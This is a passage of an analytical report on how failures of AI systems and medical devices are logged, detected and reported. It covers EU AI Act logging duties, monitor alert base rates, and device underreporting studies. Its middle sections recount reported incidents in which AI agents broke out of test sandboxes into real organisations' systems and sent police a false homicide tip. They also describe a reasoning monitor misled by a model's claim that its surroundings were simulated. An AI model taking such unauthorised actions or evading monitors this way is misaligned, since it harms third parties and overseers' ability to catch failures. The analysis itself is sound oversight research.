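Comparing groups can also provide a clue about wrong refusals. If borrowers from one group default less often than others with the same score, the model is overestimating that group's risk and probably refusing some people who would have repaid. Obermeyer's team used much the same method on the health algorithm. The comparison works only if the bank knows each borrower's group, which many lenders avoid recording.

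Outcomes can take years to arrive, so the bank should also watch for changes in its inputs. A sudden rise in blank employment fields may point to a broken form long before anyone defaults. But many harmless changes also alter the inputs, so a change is an early warning and doesn't prove a failure.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement to keep such logs. The requirement applies to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

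| Article | Who must act | What they must do | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | A period suited to the system's purpose, at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system and keep the logs under its control | The same |

Other EU or national laws can change the six-month minimum, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. Banks must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. By comparison, a provider must keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

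For most systems, the Act doesn't list the fields a log must contain. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires systems to be able to record events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks or substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. Only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a set minimum: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the people who verified the results, and the input data for any search that led to a match. The log need not include the input for a search that failed to recognise someone, so the minimum record has the same gap as in the case of the refused loans.

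Technical standards may eventually specify the details, but they are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the official standards for high-risk systems had been published by then, and it covers quality management.

None of these three duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, set new dates. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Older accounts, including *Right to History* (2026), still give the original date.

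Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that buys its loan model in 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to meet these duties. The exemption may also discourage correcting faults, because a redesign large enough to remove a serious one could bring the whole system under the Act.

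In the loan example, the required logs would probably help the bank explain a disputed refusal, provided that the supplier interprets Article 12 broadly. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes software for checking compliance, treats six items as mandatory: the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. This list is sensible but goes further than the text of the Act. A much sparser log might also comply, and *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) warns that a record can formally satisfy the logging duty without supporting human oversight.

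The logs alone would not reveal wrong approvals. A default appears in the bank's loan accounts, months or years after the model approved the loan, and Article 12 does not mention outcomes. Banks already track defaults, so the missing step is joining those records to the logs. This works only if the logs are kept long enough for defaults to appear. A log kept for six months would be deleted long before a five-year loan defaulted in its third year, though the requirement that the retention period suit the system's purpose is a good argument for keeping the log longer.

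Wrong refusals would remain hidden, because finding them takes a deliberate test or outside data, and the three articles require neither. The duty to monitor doesn't add much, because a bank fulfils it by following the governance rules in financial services law, according to the wording in Mishcon's *Article 26*. Those rules presumably give a bank more reason to worry about bad loans than about good customers it turned away. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale. It could recommend testing refusals, but the template that comes with the guidance will be voluntary.

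### Privacy and retention

The fields that make a log useful also make it sensitive. A loan log contains people's incomes and debts, and an agent's log may contain their emails. EU data protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. This conflicts with an investigator's interest in having everything recorded and kept indefinitely.

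Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an incident needs investigation. They would also keep logs for longer in riskier settings, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. Incident reports could contain redacted extracts while the full log stays with the company. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved business customers have agreements under which it stores nothing by default. Extending a default period suits failures that someone notices quickly, but if a failure takes a year to surface, nobody will have known to keep its log for longer.

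Replacing names with codes reduces the risk to privacy, but the bank has to keep the key that connects codes to people, or it can no longer link decisions to outcomes. Sidhu and colleagues also cite research on attacks that identify people in supposedly anonymous data. A partial solution is to delete old entries but keep monthly totals by version, score and outcome. The totals would still show drift, but nobody could use them to reconstruct an individual decision.

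Checking for bias may also require data on ethnicity or health that the law specially protects. The 2026 amendments let providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias when other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, would not be enough. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion protects people from later misuse of their data, but a bank that wanted to check a year later whether the correction had lasted might have to collect the data again.

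### Altered records

An organisation has a reason to change a log that proves it was at fault. Even well-meant edits can make the log unreliable as evidence. In the Horizon case, the High Court found that Fujitsu staff had been able to insert, edit or delete data in branch accounts without sub-postmasters knowing.

A common safeguard is to give each entry a fingerprint, a short code computed from the entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry then alters its fingerprint and every one that follows. Someone with full control of the log could recompute them all, so the organisation needs to deposit copies of recent fingerprints with an outsider. *Right to History* argues that people who run agents on their own computers should be entitled to a complete, tamper-evident record, since there may be no company keeping one for them.

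Fingerprints can prove that nobody changed an entry later, but not that the entry was accurate to begin with or that the system recorded every event. An outsider can check for omissions by comparing the log with records held elsewhere, such as the bank's list of applications received.

### Records split between companies

Often no single organisation holds all the fields. In the loan example, the supplier may have the list of changes to the model while the bank has the applications, the officers' decisions and the repayments. If the supplier built its product on another company's language model, that company has a third set of records. Articles 19 and 26 require each party to keep the logs it controls, but they don't require anyone to combine them.

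In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to consider a recruitment system built on another company's language model. The system's provider is legally responsible for its compliance but may be unable to get the necessary technical information from the model's developer. The employer then struggles to oversee the system.

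The Act addresses this problem by requiring providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Since the 2026 amendments, a company that fails to make such an agreement can be fined. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The deployer is not a party to this agreement, so a bank that wants the supplier's list of changes should ask for it in its own contract.

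Separate logs can be an advantage if investigators can match them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that a deployer's log is better for understanding how a tool affected an agent's behaviour, while the tool provider's log may show more about the tool's own effects. Matching the logs requires a shared identifier for each decision or session. For example, users who complain to OpenAI can include a conversation's ID so that staff can find the corresponding log. A bank could similarly give each application a number that appears in the supplier's log, the officer's decision and the loan account.

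## Who notices a failure in the logs

A large AI service stores more log entries than its staff can read, so software does most of the reading and people check the entries it flags. Whether anyone notices a failure depends on which records the software searches, what it searches for, how many alerts it raises and whether someone has time to look at them.

### How companies review logs

The simplest method is for staff to read a random sample of sessions, where a session is one conversation or one task. This works well for common failures but is close to useless for rare ones. A sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one bad session if one session in 100 goes wrong, but only a 0.3% chance if one in 100,000 does.

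Classifiers are programs that sort sessions into categories such as "harmless" and "suspicious", and they can cover every session. AI companies run several in layers, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Fast classifiers screen what people send to a model and what the model sends back. Slower ones then analyse the flagged exchanges in more depth, since no user is waiting for them to finish. Other monitors check stored logs from time to time and can find kinds of failure that the fast classifiers miss.

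People triage the remaining alerts, deciding which are real, how serious each is and who should deal with it. Sidhu and colleagues expect this work to get harder as AI systems grow, because a monitor sensitive enough to catch most incidents tends to produce more alerts than people can check.

Timing also matters, because a monitor that runs during a session can stop a failure partway through, while a review the following week can only find it after it has happened.

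All of these methods look for failures that are visible in the session itself, such as an agent entering a computer system without authorization. They can't find the sepsis patient who was given a low score or the good borrower whom the bank refused.

### Ten failures in a million sessions

Suppose an AI system runs 1,000,000 sessions, and 10 of them contain a serious failure. A detector catches 90% of serious failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. It flags 9 of the 10 failures, but it also flags about 1,000 harmless sessions, so only about one alert in 112 is real. Even Epic's first sepsis model did better, with roughly one real alert in eight.

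False alerts can outnumber real ones when the base rate, the share of sessions that contain a serious failure, is low. If that share is one in 100,000, even a very small error rate on harmless sessions produces many more false alerts than real ones.

A team that can check 200 alerts a day needs five days to check them all. The table compares checking every alert with other ways of choosing what the team reads. The last row adds a second automated check, which in this invented example keeps 90% of the real failures and dismisses 95% of the false alarms.

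| What the team reads | Serious failures included, on average | Harmless sessions included | Days of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every session | 10 | 999,990 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 sessions chosen at random | 0.01 | about 1,000 | 5 |
| Everything the detector flags | 9 | about 1,000 | 5 |
| Flagged sessions that pass a second check | 8.1 | about 50 | 0.3 |

For the same five days of reading, the detector finds about 900 times as many failures as random sampling. The second check then eliminates nearly all of that reading but misses about one more failure. Real second checks may do worse, since two classifiers trained on similar examples will probably make some of the same mistakes.

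Whether five days is acceptable depends on how quickly the sessions arrive. One team could keep up if the million sessions took a month to arrive, but if a million arrived every day, it would fall about 800 alerts further behind each day. If the team picked 200 of each day's alerts at random, it would find about two of the nine failures that the detector had caught. The share of recorded failures that someone notices, n in the formula at the start of this report, would then be about 0.18 rather than 0.9.

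A less sensitive detector could then be the better choice. One that caught 70% of failures but wrongly flagged only 0.02% of harmless sessions would raise about 207 alerts a day. The team could read nearly all of them and would find almost seven failures a day instead of two.

The company also can't easily tell how many failures the detector misses. The tenth failure is somewhere among the 998,991 sessions that the detector passed as harmless, and a sample small enough to review would almost certainly miss it. The company can estimate the 90% figure only by testing the detector on known failures, either by planting invented ones or replaying old ones. Both methods measure how well the detector catches the kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of.

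### Who finds the incidents that become public

Companies appear to find very few incidents themselves, judging by those that become public. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) analysed 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database between 2020 and 2026. Internal monitoring found 24 of them, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the other 456.

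However, the 5% figure doesn't measure how often companies notice their own failures, because the database draws on public reports. A company that finds a fault through its logs and fixes it has little reason to tell anyone. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that such incidents are probably underrepresented.

The database could greatly understate the share of failures that companies find themselves. It contains 24 incidents found by internal monitoring and 456 found by outsiders. Those counts would be the same if companies had found 2,400 failures, of which 1% became public, and outsiders had found 570, of which 80% became public. Companies would then have found 81% of the total. The discovery totals and publication rates in this example are invented, but nothing in the database rules them out.

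Mumtaz and colleagues also looked for signs that organisations had followed nine provisions from the EU's AI Act, EU data protection law and a voluntary US framework. A program searched the incident reports and the database's own fields for evidence. Words about recalls, suspensions or shutdowns, for example, counted as evidence that an organisation had withdrawn a system. For each provision, the program then classified each incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or having insufficient evidence.

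Of the incidents that internal monitoring found, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's duty to monitor systems after sale, compared with 5.3% of the rest. This comparison is close to circular, because the program used how an incident was discovered as part of its evidence of monitoring, so an organisation that found its own failure had already met most of the test. The low scores also do not establish that anyone broke the law, since the earliest incidents happened years before the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

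Of the incidents, 57.5% involved some form of recall, suspension or removal, usually after harm had occurred and under outside pressure. A keyword search could count demands for a shutdown as shutdowns, so the true share may be lower. Still, public attention seems to get systems withdrawn fairly often, so the failures that nobody outside hears about are more worrying.

In a study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues (2025), which Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported only 38.3% of incidents, which suggests that automated monitors caught most of the others. This figure is probably lower than the 95% in the public database for two reasons. Cloud operators record incidents whether or not the public hears of them, and many of their incidents are probably outages or slowdowns, which a program can detect much more easily than a fluent but wrong answer.

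The operator's monitors may miss some harm completely. Sidhu and colleagues argue that when a system's effects are spread thinly over many people, detection depends entirely on those people coming forward.

### What Anthropic found when it searched its records

The AI agent incidents of 2026 are a better test of log review than either of these figures, because the companies had detailed records that showed the failures. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also published enough dates to work out how long several of its failures went unnoticed.

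On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. It searched exercises that tested Claude's hacking ability by having it break into fictional computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and by 24 July had found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems.

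The exercises should have had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner company that built the exercises knew this. The earliest of the three incidents was in April, so the evidence had been in the records for around three months. Once Anthropic looked, it found all three in about a day.

Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. In one incident, Claude had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The library's security system removed it after about an hour, but the removal did not lead anyone to the test that had produced the package.

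Anthropic had been monitoring its internal coding agents but had paid less attention to tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, the logs of individual runs, afterwards. Sampling was a poor way to find these incidents, of which there were eventually four, across seven runs. Even a random 10% sample would have had only about an even chance of including any of the seven.

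Real-time monitoring could have helped a great deal, because each run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. Even a slow alert might have stopped Claude before it finished.

### The incident that the first search missed

The July search relied on an automated agent to pick out the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these tests in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

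Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude reviewed those, which would have taken a team reading 200 a day about 126 years. The search found the four known incidents again, and the company reported on 9 September that it had found no others of similar or worse severity.

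The scan found all four known incidents, which is somewhat reassuring. But a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The scan's designers also knew what the four looked like, and an unfamiliar kind of incident might have been harder to recognise.

A month later Anthropic disclosed more failures, which it described as much less serious. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, or worked around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world effects.

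In one case, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the instructions banned logging in, making purchases and submitting anything "destructive", but did not ban submitting forms. A monitor that only checked for explicitly banned actions could easily have passed the session as harmless.

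Claude submitted the false tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the submission in their website's records, marked as spam. For ten weeks, both organisations had a record of the failure and neither knew about it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

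| Failure | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth hacking incident | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| First three hacking incidents | April 2026 at the earliest | 24 July | From 27 July |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October |

In each row, Anthropic took much longer to find the failure than it then took to tell those affected. For the police tip, it took 72 days to find the failure and nine to tell them. A legal deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would have applied only to those nine days.

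In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

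### Monitors and reviewers that get it wrong

After the hacking incidents, Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught them. New monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The classifiers on one of its public models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three of the incidents first disclosed. The tests in which the incidents occurred had deliberately run without these classifiers to measure what the models could do. A separate set of classifiers in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two of the three.

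Anthropic also tried new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a session. They missed the incident that worried the company most, which involved the model Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true and classified the actions as causing no real harm. Any monitor that relies on the model's own account has this serious weakness, because the failures that most need catching may be the ones that the account presents as harmless. A monitor that also compared the reasoning with the network traffic would have had a better chance of catching the incident.

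People also make mistakes when they review flags. Anthropic's automated monitors also check its models' training tasks, partly to find ones that a model can pass by cheating. A person has to decide whether each flag is correct. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing tasks faster than it could vet them, and that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms.

The base rate can't fully explain why reviewers dismissed the flags. When Anthropic froze changes to the tasks for about a month in April, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems and reinstated those only once they were fixed. Faults were common, so a flag was much more likely to be right than in the million-session example. Anthropic does not explain the dismissals, although it has since tightened the criteria for them. The volume of work may have been one reason. Another may be that the people who wanted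 to use a task had an interest in its passing.

Sometimes a safeguard isn't running at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months, according to a risk report the company published in August 2026. These filters block dangerous exchanges rather than review old logs, but a log monitor could also be left off. If a monitor raises no alerts, it may be off, or there may be nothing wrong. Sending a known failure through it every day would be a simple way to check that it is working.

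### Did the logs work?

The case against logging is that the records of these incidents went unread for months. Anthropic's July review was proactive, as the company calls it, in the sense that none of the victims had complained, but a competitor's disclosure prompted it. The company found the January incident only because it was preparing files for an outside evaluator. Without those two events, detection could have taken much longer. The methods that found three incidents in a day in July were presumably available in April.

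Without the records, probably nobody would have found these failures. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and the police had a tip in a spam folder with no sign that an AI model had written it. A human contractor who had done the same things would probably not have left a complete account of every step.

Anthropic also used the transcripts to correct its own explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models, because Claude had said it believed the targets were simulated. Researchers then changed some of the evidence and restarted the models from points partway through the transcripts. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong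 claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

In July the company had pointed out that the most recent of its three models stopped its attack after realising the target was real. When researchers used the same method to rerun that model from the same transcript, it continued the attack in most runs, so the original decision to stop may have been luck. Nobody could have learned this from a single run, or from interviewing a person about why they had stopped.

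On balance, the incidents suggest that logs make machine failures easier to find, but only when someone has a reason to search. They don't support the claim that keeping logs leads to prompt detection. Both conclusions rest on a few failures at one company, Anthropic, which supplied nearly all of the dates. The table excludes failures that Anthropic hasn't found, and these may have gone unnoticed for longer than any it includes.

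Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested after seeing examples that the company had left out of the public version of its risk report. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, assessed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what their developers intended. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

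Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and did not test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. Under a separate agreement to investigate the four hacking incidents, METR gained access to transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred, so it can look for failures that Anthropic's searches missed.

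## Underreporting and late reporting

Someone who notices a failure but can't fix it has to report it to someone who can, usually the maker or a regulator. Medical device regulators hear about only a small share of incidents, and some reports reach them years late.

### How researchers count missing reports

Researchers can't count missing reports directly, so they look for incidents in another source, such as patients' charts, repair records or a registry of people with a particular implant, and check what share were reported. The other source usually misses some incidents too, so the true share is probably lower than the estimate.

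GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) surveyed staff at a nationally representative sample of US hospitals about their most significant problems with ten types of device in 1984. Staff described nearly 1,200 problems. The hospitals had reported 51% of them to someone outside the hospital, usually the manufacturer or a distributor, and made 83% of those reports orally, with no documentation. When a patient had been harmed, they reported the problem outside the hospital less than half the time. The FDA received reports of about 1% of the problems.

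The hospitals took steps to prevent 85% of the problems from happening again, most often by repairing or replacing a part. GAO concluded that communication might be good enough to solve problems locally, but that the FDA, which could act much more broadly, had no clear way of hearing about them.

In the formula for P, p is the share of noticed failures that someone reports when the operator does not fix them directly. These figures give a rough idea of its value, which is about 0.5 if a report to the maker is enough to start a correction and about 0.01 if the correction depends on the regulator. With the other invented values unchanged, P for a product that its users cannot alter would be 5.7% in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

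The 1% rate is out of date, because hospitals had no duty to report then and manufacturers had none until December 1984. Even after that, only about a quarter of the manufacturers that the FDA expected to report did so in any given year, according to GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989), though GAO could not determine how many of the others were breaking the rule. Congress passed a stronger law in 1990, and manufacturers sent almost four times as many reports in fiscal years 1991 to 1994 as in the four years before. But GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) concluded that the system gave no early warning, because the FDA did not systematically ensure that reported problems received prompt attention.

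GAO's hospital survey could count only the problems that staff had noticed and remembered. For *Surveillance of Medical Device–Related Hazards and Adverse Events in Hospitalized Patients* (2004), Samore, Evans and colleagues looked for harm from devices among 20,441 patients at a 520-bed US hospital, using diagnosis codes, engineers' work logs, a patient survey and computer programs that flagged suspicious entries in the hospital's records. Staff had described 1.6 harmful events per 1,000 admissions in voluntary internal reports. All the methods together found 83.7, so staff had reported about 2%.

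Some of the diagnosis codes may describe harm that happened before the patient arrived, which would make the reporting rate look too low. But the methods mostly found different events, which suggests that there were others none of them found. The 2% figure also doesn't separate events that nobody noticed from events that staff noticed but did not report. As with AI monitors, searching the records meant checking many false alarms, and only about one computer flag in 13 pointed to a real hazard or injury.

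In *The Need for Greater Reporting of Medical Device Incidents*, Craig, O'Meley and Carter estimate an even lower reporting rate for ventilators in Australian intensive care. One large public health service recorded about one failure a year for each of its 200 ventilators and reported none of them to the national regulator. If the country's 4,170 intensive care ventilators fail at the same rate, there are around 4,000 failures a year, but the regulator received an average of 15 reports a year, or under 0.4% of failures. The estimate is weak because it extrapolates from a single health service, and many of the failures may have been minor faults that posed little danger.

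Underreporting is better measured for drugs. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries, each of which compared official reports with a more intensive search for side effects. In the median study, 94% of the side effects went unreported. The median was still 85% among studies of a specific serious reaction to a particular drug.

| Where and when | What researchers compared reports with | Share reported |
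|---|---|---|
| US hospitals, 1984 (GAO) | Problems that staff described | 51% to anyone outside, about 1% to the FDA |
| One US hospital, 2000 (Samore and colleagues) | Several searches of hospital records and a patient survey | About 2%, within the hospital |
| Australian intensive care (Craig and colleagues) | Ventilator failures at one health service, scaled up | Under 0.4% to the regulator |
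| Drugs, 12 countries | Intensive searches for side effects | 6% in the median study |

No row gives a current national rate for devices. The studies also define "incident" differently, which alone could explain much of the difference between 0.4% and 6%.

### Reports that arrive late

Manufacturers submit more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, so the FDA depends heavily on how quickly they pass on what they learn. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) measured reporting times for 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. They compared the date each manufacturer said it learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report. The legal limit is normally 30 days.

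| Time from manufacturer to FDA | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The journal's publisher, BMJ Group, announced that over 1.2 million reports had missed the deadline. That figure includes undated reports as well as late ones. Only 600,497 reports, or about 13.5%, could be shown to be late. The share would be 29% if every undated report were late, and 16% if undated reports were late as often as dated ones.

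Manufacturers seem to report deaths faster than other events. About 7% of death reports (1,004) were demonstrably late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. But among reports with valid dates, those about the highest-risk devices were late more often (22.4%) than those about the lowest-risk devices (6.9%).

Three manufacturers accounted for 54.8% of the late reports: Becton Dickinson for 25.2%, Medtronic for 19.5% and Dentsply for 10.1%. The reports also tended to arrive in batches. Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, describes one glucose monitor that accounted for 7% of all the late reports, or about 42,000. Its manufacturer had been sending a steady flow of reports on time, then sent all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. Before then, FDA staff watching the reports would have had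 little reason to suspect that so many were missing.

Everhart said in AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025) that such batches suggest manufacturers "might be sitting on this information, maybe not in a nefarious way". The study could not establish their motives. Some may have knowingly withheld reports, and others may have been checking what had happened, but the rules don't allow late reports for either reason.

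BD offered a different explanation. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that an inspection in March 2020 had led the company to review 2 million service records going back to 2018, and that its late reports came from this review rather than from delayed customer complaints. If that is right, BD had evidence of reportable events in its own files and did not recognise it until it searched them, much as Anthropic had transcripts of Claude's intrusions. The search then made BD look like the worst offender in the data, while a manufacturer that never searched its old records would have looked better.

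Everhart and colleagues could not count complaints that manufacturers never sent to the FDA, or measure the time between a failure and the manufacturer hearing about it. They recommended that the FDA make the manufacturer's notification date a compulsory field, take action against repeat offenders and publish the names of manufacturers with many late reports. Requiring the date would take little effort and would at least show how many of the undated reports were late.

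### The complaints that Philips withheld

Philips used a sound-absorbing foam in its breathing machines, which treat sleep apnoea and help patients who cannot breathe well on their own. The foam could crumble in heat and humidity and send particles into the air patients breathed. ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette found that Philips received its first complaints in 2010 and had more than 500 by the end of 2014. It withheld more than 3,700 complaints over 11 years.

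According to the FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines*, Philips submitted 30 reports between 2011 and April 2021 that it linked to the foam. None described an injury or death. The FDA had therefore received fewer than 1% of the complaints the company held.

Philips employees knew more than these reports suggested. In 2015 the company learned that foam was degrading in ventilators in Japan. It repaired those machines but kept using the foam elsewhere. In 2018 an engineer emailed the foam's supplier that the material was getting into the air path, which was "not a good situation for our users". Philips did not open a formal investigation until 2019, and it announced a recall in June 2021.

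Philips told the reporters that it had evaluated the complaints case by case, had at first decided they did not need reporting, and later submitted them "out of an abundance of caution". It also said it learned of the problem's potential significance only in early 2021. The FDA, however, confirmed that Philips had held numerous complaints that it should have submitted. Evaluating each case separately may partly explain the late reporting, since black dust in one machine could be dirt, but this explanation is much less convincing once there are hundreds of similar complaints, some of them naming the foam. The late reports also concerned problems other than the foam. Philips and its sister companies were late in submitting at least 60,000 complaints from 2010 onwards, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *With every breath*.

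Reports rose steeply once the problem became public. Philips filed more than 20,000 in the year after April 2021, according to HomeCare, and the FDA has since counted more than 116,000, including 561 reports of deaths. A report does not establish that the foam caused the harm. The number rose because users had learned what the black particles might be and Philips had started submitting complaints from its files, not because the machines had suddenly become far more dangerous.

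Something similar happened in Australia with surgical mesh for pelvic conditions. The regulator received 63 reports up to 2012 and another 186 by May 2017, as public awareness grew. By August 2017, 2,400 women had described complications to a consumer health organisation. Some of those accounts may be duplicates or concern operations abroad, but the regulator had clearly heard from only a small proportion of the people affected.

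### Why few reports do not show that a product is safe

According to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, the number of reports alone cannot even establish whether a problem exists. Suppose two products are each used a million times. The first fails 200 times, and people notice half of the failures and report a tenth of those, which makes 10 reports. The second fails 25 times as often, or 5,000 times, but people notice only a tenth of the failures and report 2% of those, which also makes 10 reports.

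A lack of reports is also weak evidence that a product has had no incidents. Craig and colleagues give a reporting rate of 0.5%, which they attribute to the FDA. If each incident has that chance of leading to a report, a product involved in 100 incidents would have a 61% chance of having no reports.

This makes it hard to interpret the small number of reports about medical software. In *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, Ceross and Bergmann (2021) found 215 reports about stand-alone software among 5.1 million device reports from 2015 to 2019. They attribute the low number partly to the scarcity of such products, since they identified only 515 among 2.6 million registered devices. But software also had only about a fifth as many reports per registered product as devices in general. Software may be safer, or its failures may be harder to notice. The comparison can't distinguish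 these explanations, and it doesn't account for how often each product is used.

The record that Babic and colleagues compiled for AI-based devices is similarly thin, with 943 reports for 823 devices. Their figure of over 98% of reports coming from fewer than five devices looks too high. In their own breakdown, the four product types with the most reports account for 776 of the 943, or 82%, and no four devices could account for more than that. Most of the reports are about two product types, a laboratory system for identifying microbes (319 reports) and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app (275).

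Many of the reports lack basic facts, and the gaps are larger than for devices in general:

| Missing information | AI-based devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |

A log could automatically supply the date and software version, but it could not make the user cooperate. In one case, the glucose monitor's manufacturer wrote that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

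The FDA's categories can also mislead. Two of the 943 reports are classified as deaths, both involving the glucose monitor, but neither report attributes the death to the device. Another report records an injury after heart-imaging software gave a false negative, which the manufacturer later traced to an analyst's mistake. The categories can also understate danger. A platform that sends alarms about hospital patients to staff has only two reports, but both describe emergency alerts that never reached the right people, a fault that could kill someone if it happened again.

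Some failures fit no reporting category. Suppose a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 of them have it. The device's estimates are far too high, but a doctor who sees one healthy patient with an 80% score has nothing to report, since a correct device would also give that score to some healthy patients. The same applies to drift and to bias against one group. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes in training data, conditions of use and performance. These updates would cover failures that no single report can describe, although manufacturers would still have to look for those failures.

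Doctors may also stop using software that doesn't help them. Babic and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a triage tool that emergency doctors ignore because they find it useless. Nobody would normally regard this as a malfunction, so the manufacturer may never hear about it, and the FDA won't.

### Why people do not report

People can't report a device if they don't realise it caused the harm. Women with complications from surgical mesh often saw general practitioners or pain specialists years after the operation, and some did not know they had a mesh. A rare lymphoma linked to breast implants appears eight years after surgery on average. With decision software, the person who sees the harm may not know software was involved. A doctor treating advanced sepsis may never look up the risk score the software gave the patient the day before.

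Other incidents seem too minor or too familiar to report. When hospital engineers fix a fault, the matter appears closed. The Australian health service repaired 66% of its ventilator failures in-house. Doctors also tend not to report known complications because they assume that someone has measured the rate and found it acceptable, so a later rise in the rate may go unnoticed.

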